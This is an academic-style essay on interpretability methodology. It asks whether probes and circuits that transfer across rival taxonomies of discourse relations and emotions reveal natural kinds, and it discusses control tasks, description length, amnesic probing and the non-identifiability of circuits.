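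The words "and nothing else" are essential when applying the reply to circuits. At a low enough threshold, any two discourse relations share the general machinery for choosing an ending. Because every relation uses that machinery, sharing it doesn't make an arbitrary pair, such as Result and Contrast, a kind. To show that Result and Reason form a kind, a researcher should therefore look for connections that both use and Contrast does not.

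However, de Canson defends a choice between a category and its subtypes, and PDTB and RST are not related in that way. When taxonomies cross-cut, a realist must either show that one of them fits the mechanisms better or agree with Dupré that both can fit.

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) gives realists another option by dropping the requirement for a mechanism. For Slater, a cluster of properties is a kind because it has the stability that mechanisms were supposed to provide. A model's distinction could then qualify if its properties stayed together across many thresholds and tasks, whatever circuit produced them. This avoids the dispute over where a circuit ends, but without a mechanism it is harder to predict when the cluster will break up.

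### Are emotions natural kinds?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether emotions are natural kinds. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, Barrett (2006) considered anger, sadness, fear and a few other emotions, and derived a test from each of two ideas of what a natural kind is.

If a kind is a cluster of observable properties, the signs of anger should appear together and in proportion. Blood pressure should rise as a scowl forms and the person feels an urge to hit or yell. Barrett cited studies in which such responses correlated modestly, negatively or not at all. Facial behaviour and reported feelings sometimes matched better, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.52 for anger and sadness in one study, and 0.73 and 0.74 for amusement and sadness in another. But such studies often couldn't rule out that both measures simply followed how pleasant or how aroused people felt. Effect sizes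 for such broad dimensions reached 0.76 to 0.90.

If a kind is defined by a common cause, weak correlations don't refute it. The same anger mechanism could make a driver shake his fist and an executive seethe in silence. Barrett therefore looked for other evidence of separate mechanisms, including people's reports of what they feel. People who report one negative emotion tend to report the others too, so questionnaires for sadness or fear often fail to measure anything distinct. She suggested that people's perception groups emotional processes into categories that may not match what causes them.

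Barrett reviewed evidence that might count against natural kinds and referred readers elsewhere for evidence in favour. Defenders explain the weak correlations by saying that people hide their feelings, that faces and hearts react at different speeds, and that laboratory stimuli may be too mild. Barrett accepted that any of these may be correct, but thought it equally plausible that the clusters don't exist.

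Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) claimed that their meta-analysis supported discrete emotions, and Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*. The rival view is that an emotion results when people apply everyday concepts to what they feel. Kurth (2018), in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?*, argued that this view counts the wrong states as emotions and misdescribes what emotions do.

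*How to Define Emotions Scientifically* accepts that the traditional emotion categories are not natural kinds, but denies that scientists can find natural kinds only among the simpler ingredients of emotions. It argues that they could keep looking for discrete emotions if they were willing to revise the categories heavily, much as researchers revised the category of memory after studying the amnesic patient H.M.

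Taylor argues in *Emotions, Concepts and the Indeterminacy of Natural Kinds* that the debate has reached an impasse because natural kinds are indeterminate in certain ways. For example, Boyd's definition doesn't specify how strongly properties must correlate, so two people could agree that the correlation is 0.5 and still disagree about whether anger is a kind.

Evidence from a language model is unlikely to resolve this dispute. Suppose the model's emotion directions form a circle by valence and arousal. Barrett's supporters might welcome this, but believers in a distinct fear mechanism would also expect it, since people describe both fear and anger as unpleasant and agitated. Suppose instead that the model has a clean, separate direction for anger. Barrett could expect that too, because people who use the concept of anger to sort their feelings will also use it when they write. Both sides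 would roughly predict either result, so we would learn little from it about the causes of emotion in people.

### Tracking a convention

A model trained on human writing learns how people use their categories, whatever those categories are based on. De Canson gives the example of weeds, defined as the plants people dislike. A model could learn perfectly which plants gardeners call weeds even if those plants, like the stars in the constellation Leo, had little else in common.

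Some researchers set the convention themselves. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept, had a language model write passages with and without it, and used a second prompt to label the passages by the same definition. They revised that prompt until its labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 labels that people had made using that definition. Probes with fewer than 80 parameters could detect the concepts with good accuracy.

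This is good evidence that activations carry information about envy as Abdelwahab and colleagues defined it. The choice of definition may not matter for their purpose, which is to monitor models using little compute. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* uses the term "practical kinds" for classes that people define because they are useful, and puts off the question of whether those classes are real.

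A conventional category can also turn out to correspond to a natural kind. *The Distinction between Psychological Kinds and Natural Kinds Revisited* explains that, for Boyd, a category that depends on human minds can still be a natural kind if it supports inductive generalisation. If gardeners mostly dislike plants that spread quickly in disturbed soil, someone who learns that an unfamiliar plant is a weed can predict how it will grow. A botanist would have to measure plants to check that prediction, because the model's direction for weeds would look the same whether or not the prediction was right.

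For emotions, the equivalent is to measure bodies and behaviour. Discourse relations are a more favourable case because they hold between pieces of text, which is what the model learns from. If a distinction between causes and contrasts predicts how writers continue, the model's success is direct evidence about part of the domain, though not about how readers understand the passage, which the annotation schemes also try to capture.

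A distinction might also reflect the way neural networks process data, rather than human usage or the domain. Cameron Buckner raised this problem in a 2020 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. He reviewed research suggesting that networks may detect features in these images that help with prediction but that people can't make sense of. He asked whether such features are proper objects of scientific study or artifacts of the network's processing. Transfer between two human taxonomies wouldn't answer his question, because the same network processes both sets of texts.

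## What agreement across taxonomies can and cannot show

When researchers find a mechanism with one taxonomy and then show that it works under a rival, they rely on an argument with four premises.

1. The two taxonomies conflict over the passages in her test.
2. She fixed the mechanism before she used the second taxonomy.
3. The mechanism succeeds under the second taxonomy.
4. No shared cue, mapping or general skill explains the success.

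She concludes that the distinction the model draws is not specific to either taxonomy, since she could have found it by starting from either one. It is still unclear what the distinction is. A direction that works both for Ekman's anger and for stories annotators sorted by blame might track anger, blame, or something people have no word for.

### Conflict, freezing and success

The experiment needs passages on which the taxonomies conflict, but Miao and Kan's mapping removes some of the conflict between PDTB and SDRT, as it does for RST. It translates ten SDRT relations into eight PDTB ones, including Narration into Precedence. "After Bob ate, he phoned Ann" is Narration in SDRT but Succession in PDTB. Their procedure would present it as something like "Bob ate, then he phoned Ann", which is Precedence in PDTB, so it would remove the disagreement before the circuit runs.

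The wrong endings have a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the first half of each passage, a connective, and a definition adapted from PDTB's guidelines. So even in the RST and SDRT items, one of the two endings is based on PDTB's definition of a relation.

A researcher can easily break the second premise by accident. If they try a probe at each of 24 layers and report the layer that did best on the new labels, they have used those labels to choose the probe. If each layer had a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still too high.

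What agreement shows also depends on which parts of the test are frozen between taxonomies. Miao and Kan took their list of connections from PDTB, but the signals they patched along those connections came from the model's run on the new passage. Their result suggests that the information travels by the same route under PDTB and RST, but it doesn't show that the information arrives in the same form. A probe trained on PDTB and applied to RST with frozen weights would be a harder test, because it would fail if the model encoded RST's causes differently from PDTB's.

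How well a circuit appears to transfer depends on how many connections the researcher chooses to include. The PDTB circuits did well on the Catan chat logs with about 200 connections, but with 100 they restored only about half of the model's behaviour.

### Agreement is half of the test

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests. A score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it, so two scores may agree only because the tests share a method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

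In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may mostly have been recording whom they liked.

For language models, the concepts take the place of traits, and the taxonomies (with their texts) take the place of methods. Say a researcher trains four probes. Two of them learn anger and fear from stories that annotators labelled with those words. For the other two, the annotators used no emotion words. They noted whether a character blamed somebody for a known wrong, which she counts as anger, or faced an uncertain threat, which she counts as fear. She runs all four probes on the same 1,000 new stories and correlates their scores. The results might look like this:

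| | Anger (words) | Fear (words) | Anger (appraisals) | Fear (appraisals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (words) | (0.90) | | | |
| Fear (words) | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Anger (appraisals) | **0.60** | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Fear (appraisals) | 0.25 | **0.55** | 0.45 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the agreement between two probes that she trained on separate halves of the same labelled stories. The bold figures show agreement on the same concept across taxonomies. They are well above zero, as convergent validity requires. They are also higher than the figures for pairs that differ in both concept and taxonomy (0.20 and 0.25) and for pairs that differ only in concept (0.40 and 0.45). Campbell and Fiske found that real data often failed these last two comparisons. They also wanted the concepts to be related to each other in the same way under every method, but she would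 need a third concept, such as joy, to check this.

If all four probes had learned only to detect unpleasantness, the bold figures could still be about 0.6, but the correlations between anger and fear would be about as high. The bold figures alone therefore can't show whether the probes distinguish anger from fear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks. If scores on one mathematics test predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on history trivia, it is hard to say that either test measures mathematical ability in particular.

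High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects the intended concept rather than a correlated one. Klein (2026) showed this with restaurant reviews in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Klein trained probes to detect whether a reviewer liked the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Among probes for one model that were about equally accurate, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training data, the shift in the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Similarly, if angry characters shout in both of a researcher's story collections, a probe that detects shouting rather than anger will still transfer between them.

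Interventions need to be tested separately across all the concepts in a set, because a selective probe does not guarantee selective steering. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested each probe on every concept in a set. The probes did well on their own concepts and no better than chance on unrelated ones, but steering was less selective.

Miao and Kan's circuits for different relations share 80 to 120 of their 200 strongest connections. They share only about 20 with the circuit for "John and Mary went to a bar", which Miao and Kan used to represent general language ability. The discourse circuits therefore share many connections that this comparison doesn't control for, and those connections may account for some of the transfer. The circuit that Miao and Kan built by merging all 13 relations is a better comparison. The circuits for individual relations outperformed it on all three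 new datasets, which is some discriminant evidence. But the merged circuit had only 137 connections, so its size may explain part of the difference.

### Tests that a rival explanation would fail

Scientists call a result robust when they reach it by several different means. William Wimsatt explained why this is reassuring in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler et al., 2012). If three methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

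Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion, citing research on group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms. Biologists with different sympathies had built twelve mathematical models, nearly all of which implied that group selection rarely matters. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles and found that selection between groups could overwhelm selection between individuals. He reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, with at least three of them in every model.

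Schupbach's argument in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) implies that a researcher does not need fully independent taxonomies. He holds that a new test adds support when the favoured explanation predicts success and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts failure. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then found that other kinds of pollen and powdered minerals jiggled too. The experiments were not independent, since they shared the water and most of the set-up. The minerals were still informative, because powdered stone should have stayed still if a vital force in the pollen had caused the motion.

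Testing a discourse circuit under three more taxonomies adds little evidence that it represents discourse relations if every test sentence contains "because", since the circuit may only be passing along the connective. One test on passages with no connective would be more informative, since a circuit that only passes along the connective should fail it.

### How much a successful transfer should count

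The effect of such a test is easy to calculate. Imagine 100 studies, and assume that the model really has the distinction in 30 of them. If a real distinction transfers 90% of the time, those 30 studies produce 27 successes. In the other 70, shared cues can still produce a transfer. If they do so 80% of the time, there are another 56 successes, and the probability that a given success reflects a real distinction is

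27 ÷ (27 + 56) ≈ 0.33.

The researcher started at 0.30, so she has learned almost nothing. If she removes enough cues to cut the 80% to 20%, there are only 14 false successes, and the probability becomes

27 ÷ (27 + 14) ≈ 0.66.

This is Bayes' theorem with counts in place of probabilities. The numbers are invented, but they show that effort is better spent on something other than perfecting the mechanism. Even if real distinctions always transferred, the first result would have risen only from 0.33 to 0.35.

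She then tries a third taxonomy. If cues have an independent 20% chance of misleading her this time, about 3 of the 14 false successes and 24 of the 27 real ones will repeat, and the probability that a success is real rises to 0.90. But if the third taxonomy shares the cue that misled her under the second, all 14 false successes will repeat and the probability falls to 0.63. The additional success then slightly weakens her case, because the cue predicts success more reliably than a real distinction does.

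### Why rival taxonomies are seldom independent

Many taxonomies draw on earlier ones. SWBD-DAMSL is a version of DAMSL, and Cai and colleagues took one of their relations from PDTB. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows only that a measurement is reliable, and it becomes evidence of validity as the methods grow more different. Agreement between a taxonomy and one derived from it is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

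Even separate schemes can become linked later. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, which makes agreement between the two weaker evidence. Something similar happened with GDTB, one of Miao and Kan's test sets. It has PDTB-style labels for the GUM texts, and its makers used an automatic method for converting RST labels into PDTB ones.

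Taxonomies also share everyday vocabulary. Annotators bring their own understanding of words like "cause" or "angry" to the task, whatever their manual says. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text Alone* describes a language model trained to predict how people's answers to survey questions correlate, using only the text of the questions. On new questions, its accuracy was 0.59 for pairs of questions and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales, where 1 would be perfect. So when two questionnaires agree, a good part of the agreement may be predictable from their wording. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* describes what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies", in which one label covers different constructs or one construct goes by different labels.

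Finally, the model's training data may have included the annotation manuals. Miao and Kan think GPT-2 is unlikely to have trained on the annotated texts, partly because its makers excluded paywalled sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. But annotation manuals and papers comparing the frameworks are often free online, and newer models train on far more of the web. A model could learn from such papers which RST labels correspond to which PDTB labels. A researcher could reduce this risk by using a taxonomy devised after the model's training data ended, though its authors would still use ordinary words. Comparing several models doesn't remove the problem if they trained on similar text.

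The matrix can correct for some of this dependence. If a shared habit of annotators added 0.2 to every correlation between taxonomies, the bold figures would still exceed the others by the same amount. But a cue for one concept, such as the word "furious" in angry stories, raises only the agreement on anger, as a real distinction would. To rule out such a cue, the researcher has to remove the word and rerun the test.

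### From the model to the world

The argument shows that a distinction marks a natural kind in the world only if we add the premise that the model has the distinction because the domain itself divides there, and not just because people write as if it does. A direction for the constellation Leo would not satisfy this premise, even if it worked on both star charts and horoscopes.

Wimsatt treats robustness as a criterion of reality. We believe a table is real partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. But we see and touch the table itself, whereas a researcher who tests two taxonomies on one language model is examining the model, which learned about anger from what people wrote. The philosopher Mieke Boon is more cautious than Wimsatt, even about ordinary science. Soler quotes her view that robustness "cannot function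 as a truth-maker" and reports that she thinks successful scientists achieve reliability instead.

### When transfer fails

When cues are controlled, how strongly a failed transfer counts against a distinction depends on how often real distinctions transfer. In the example with a 20% chance of false success, 3 of the 30 real distinctions fail to transfer, as do 56 of the other 70, so a failure lowers the probability that a distinction is real from 0.30 to about 0.05. This assumes that real distinctions transfer 90% of the time. If a faulty mapping or an unfamiliar genre reduces that rate to 50%, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.21.

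The easiest cause to see in Miao and Kan's results is a change of genre. In one Catan log, a player types "yay!!!!!" and then "I don't care who wins now". With 30 connections, the PDTB circuit got this item wrong and the SDRT circuit got it right. Newspapers contain few such outbursts, so the failure may have little to do with how the frameworks define relations. Changing the genre while keeping the taxonomy would test this, for instance by having annotators apply PDTB to the Catan logs. GDTB is a partial test because it applies PDTB's relations to genres outside the *Wall Street Journal*. The PDTB circuits did well on it.

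A poor mapping should produce failures that cluster around particular labels. If a circuit works wherever experts agree on the translation but fails on RST's "cause", which Miao and Kan's table can translate wrongly, the table is more likely to be wrong than the circuit. Stegenga describes this problem more generally. Evidence from different techniques often comes in different "languages", and scientists need background assumptions to translate it before they can say whether it agrees.

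One of the taxonomies may also rest on an artifact, which can be hard to establish. Biologists using early electron microscopes saw a bag-shaped structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which biologists now regard as a product of sample preparation. Stegenga cites Nicolas Rasmussen's argument that several preparation methods had agreed on the mesosome, and that this agreement had misled people. Schupbach cites Sylvia Culp, who held that the mesosome appeared with some methods and not others, and that this was how biologists discovered it was an artifact. The equivalent test for an annotation scheme is to change the procedure, for example by asking PDTB annotators to choose a relation without first inserting a connective, and to treat any labels that change as suspect.

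Both distinctions may also be real, as they are in the sentences about Bob's lunch. If so, a researcher should be able to find a separate mechanism for each taxonomy and show that the model uses both.

Stegenga doubts that scientists can usually resolve such cases. In 2009, clinicians believed that influenza spreads by contact, because outbreaks rarely scattered over long distances, while mathematical models supported the possibility of airborne spread. Nobody had a principled way to combine the two kinds of evidence, and he called robustness "worse than useless" in such situations. That seems too harsh for work on language models, where a researcher can often change the genre, the mapping or the annotation procedure separately and repeat the test. Campbell and Fiske also saw some value in disagreement. If two sound methods of measuring a trait don't converge, the trait may not be a single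 thing, and psychologists may need a better concept more than a better test.

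## Ruling out the probe and the dataset

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so the distinction it draws may come from the labels rather than from the model. Even if a model's activations recorded only which words a passage contains, a probe could learn from a few thousand labelled passages that "so" goes with Result and "but" with Contrast, and then transfer from PDTB to RST.

### What a probe can learn by itself

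Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as singular noun, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they made a control task, in which they picked a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

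selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could do nearly as well on tags unrelated to grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the real tags only to 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points.

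Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

Later researchers found faults in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it looks nothing like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random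 task, because activations often identify the word, which is most of what the task requires.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but researchers can now tailor them to a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether activations from one step of a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early steps work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a step's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the control probes in one model and 0.263 higher in another, on a scale where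 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A researcher could treat connectives the same way. Suppose she has 100 passages with "while", 60 temporal and 40 contrastive, and PDTB and RST annotators usually agree on which are which. She shuffles the labels among these passages, does the same for every other connective, and trains a control probe on the result. The control probe can learn that "while" is usually temporal, but not which passages are exceptions, so it should score about 60% on the "while" passages. If her real probe scores 85% on these passages under PDTB but only 61% under RST, the connective explains nearly all of what transferred to RST.

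### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work as well as how often it is right. They imagine that Alice has the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe, then correct its mistakes. The total cost is

description length = bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

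where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over all the passages.

Alice needs 1,000 bits to send the labels directly for 1,000 passages split evenly between Result and Contrast. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time cuts this to 152 bits. If she can describe the probe in 100 bits, the total is 252. A probe that had memorised the passages might be just as accurate but take 900 bits to describe, for a total of 1,052, which is more than sending the labels directly.

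Voita and Titov also tried a method that doesn't require describing the probe. The probe learns from a small part of the data, predicts the next part, learns from that too, and repeats this with each later part. If it needs many examples before it predicts well, its early mistakes increase the total. The two methods gave similar results.

On ELMo's first layer, the real part-of-speech tags took 85 kilobits to describe and random tags took 470. Comparing description lengths was most useful at the embedding layer, where each word has the same set of numbers in every sentence. Accuracy there was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was longer (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by description length gave the right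 order for all ten.

A short description length shows that a label is easy to read from the activations. We can use description length to detect a probe that memorises, but not to distinguish a concept from a surface cue that predicts the same label, such as the word "because", which is also easy to read from the activations.

### Repeated items in the test data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the data. In edge probing, a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. The researchers checked 17 datasets for test items that had appeared in the training data with only one label, so that a probe could answer from memory. These items made up 98.06% of one part-of-speech dataset and 89.73% of another, but only 3.35% of a dataset about relations between nouns.

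They then removed the repeated items and compared BERT, a 2018 Google language model, with an untrained copy that had random weights. On the dataset with 89.73% repeats, a linear probe scored 79.74% with BERT and 25.93% with the untrained copy after the removal. BERT lost about 16% of its original accuracy, and the untrained copy lost 59%. The untrained networks lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets.

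However, filtering didn't always reveal a benefit from training. When the task was to decide whether two words in newspaper text had a direct grammatical link, linear probes scored 64.45% with BERT and 63.14% with the untrained copy. The gap was larger with a probe that had a hidden layer, 86.72% against 80.05%, so the measured benefit of training also depended on the probe.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets, because ordinary accuracy separates trained from untrained networks once the repeats are removed. They also point out that a standard approximation of a simple probe's description length depends only on the number of weights and examples, so it would be the same for both networks. They don't reject Voita and Titov's method in general.

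Passages that appear in both the training and test data are a particular danger when comparing taxonomies, because researchers like to use texts annotated under both. If a researcher trains a probe on PDTB labels and tests it on RST labels for the same passages, the probe may succeed by recognising the passages. Of the 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles with both sets of labels, she should use, say, 300 for training and the other 85 for testing under both taxonomies.

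### Information that the model doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences, and for one type of network they scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs had mixed tenses.

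Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the embeddings started out random, both scores fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the network's task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance.

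Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label, then checked how well BERT still predicted words.

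| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical link between words | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase in BERT quite well, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. They suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt performance.

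The last column is essential for interpreting the second row. To remove information about grammatical links, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical links, so removing grammatical links had removed other information too.

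Removal is well suited to testing transfer between taxonomies. A researcher could delete whatever PDTB-trained probes use to detect "causal" relations, then measure how well the model continues passages that RST annotators labeled causal. If the model gets much worse at these passages but not at others, and random deletions have little effect, this is evidence that the model uses something both taxonomies capture.

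### Five baselines for a transfer score

If a frozen probe scores 80% under a second taxonomy, the researcher still needs to know what something simpler would have scored.

The simplest comparison is a probe on the word embeddings. If it transfers as well as a probe on the tenth layer, the computation between them isn't needed to explain the result.

An untrained network is a strong baseline because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words. Voita and Titov put random layers on top of ELMo's trained embeddings and probed for part of speech. The probe scored 95.7% on the random layers, compared with 91.3% on the embeddings alone and 97.8% on the first layer of the trained model. The random layers therefore gave about two-thirds of the trained layer's gain over the embeddings.

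Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to keep the passages for their concept probes free of wording that would give away the concept. Each passage with a concept and its partner without it were meant to follow the same sentence pattern, taken from an old book. For ambition, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" is paired with a passage in which Sarah needs her followers to see something. Even so, a bag-of-words probe, which ignores word order by averaging the embeddings of all the words in a passage, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last word's activations at layer 15 of the same model, Llama-3-8B, reached 91%.

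Abdelwahab and colleagues reply that averaging fails on longer texts. They wrote stories in which only two of 32 sentences expressed the concept. The output of a probe on the latest word's activations rose and fell in the right places, while the output of a probe on the average over the story so far did not. But an average over a whole story dilutes any single sentence. Averaging only the words of the current sentence would be a fairer test of whether vocabulary is enough.

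Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the correct ones, where accuracy fell to about 50%. This doesn't rule out memorising, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would also score about 50% on the correct ones. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorising because they tested each probe on the same random tags it had learned. The small size of Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes is better evidence against memorising. With only 40 parameters, the probes still detected ambition with at least 75% accuracy in three layers of Llama-3-8B.

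The fourth baseline is a shuffled mapping. The researcher keeps the probe and the RST passages but randomly reassigns the PDTB labels in the table that translates between RST and PDTB, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real table beats 990 of the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. Individual shuffles can also show how fine a distinction transferred. Suppose the real table scores 70%, most shuffles score about 30%, and a shuffle that only swaps Result and Reason scores 65%. Then the probe detects causal links in the RST passages but barely distinguishes their direction.

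Sometimes the table also determines the connective in the prompt, as in Miao and Kan's experiments. The researcher then has to rebuild the prompts for each shuffle. If a circuit does just as well when causal passages contain "although", it is probably responding to the connective.

Finally, she needs a mechanism from an unrelated task as a control, such as the circuit for "John and Mary went to a bar", which restored about half of the model's behaviour on discourse. For steering, she could use a direction for formality, scaled to the same length as her direction for anger. If both make readers rate the output as angrier, the change may come simply from disturbing the model.

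The baselines overlap, so a researcher can't add them up. If word embeddings transfer at 65%, an untrained network at 60% and a bag of words at 72%, a probe that transfers at 80% leads the strongest baseline by eight points, however far it is above chance.

### Why intervention doesn't settle the matter

An intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe reads, but several incompatible explanations of how it does so can pass the same test.

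Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

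The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and on average each allowed about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that could represent their steps. They tested each match by copying activations from one run into another and checking that the output changed as the procedure required. Both procedures passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

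When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks at once, so this may also reduce the number for them, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to check. Méloux and colleagues add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

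Many different circuits can pass the same faithfulness test, which makes it harder to interpret both overlap and a lack of overlap between circuits found with rival taxonomies. If a search with PDTB labels and a search with RST labels return circuits that share few connections, the model could still have one mechanism for both, since each search may have found a different one of the passing circuits. If a PDTB circuit transfers to RST, another equally faithful PDTB circuit might not. A researcher should therefore repeat the search with different samples of passages and report how many of the resulting circuits transfer.

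In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem with a method that searches for a procedure inside a network. Researchers train a map that translates activations into the procedure's variables and back. They translate the activations from two runs, swap one variable between them, translate back, and let the network finish running. If its answer matches the procedure's answer after the same swap, the test counts as a success.

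Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, for any procedure and any network that solves the task, there is a map that makes the two match. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then identify the inputs from their activations and replace those activations with ones that lead to the required answer, so the map produces the match that the researcher credits to the network.

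They also trained such maps, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The procedure matched language models with random weights on 100% of held-out tests, even though those models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on fully trained models. But researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything the model encodes in another form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They note that their proof guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

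Even a linear map is only a partial safeguard. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) cites earlier work in which linear searches had substantial effects in untrained models. Once these effects were corrected for, the searches were on average less selective than several simpler methods, including subtracting one average activation from another. A researcher who uses such a search should also run it on an untrained copy of the model.

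Rozner and Shain propose briefly training a model on one odd example and seeing where else the change spreads, which doesn't require searching for a direction or a circuit. For example, they train it to write "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model also starts to write "glam" for ducks on a pond, but not for people who duck under a branch, it treats the two senses differently.

In one experiment, researchers studied the ending "-er", which makes a noun in "teacher" and a comparison in "taller". They trained RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, to drop the ending in one sentence, then measured the effect on other sentences. How the effect spread separated the two uses with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 in an untrained copy of the model. Comparing the activations of the two kinds of word did just as well at the best layer, but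 scored only 0.66 at the last one. That comparison also doesn't show that the activations affect what the model does.

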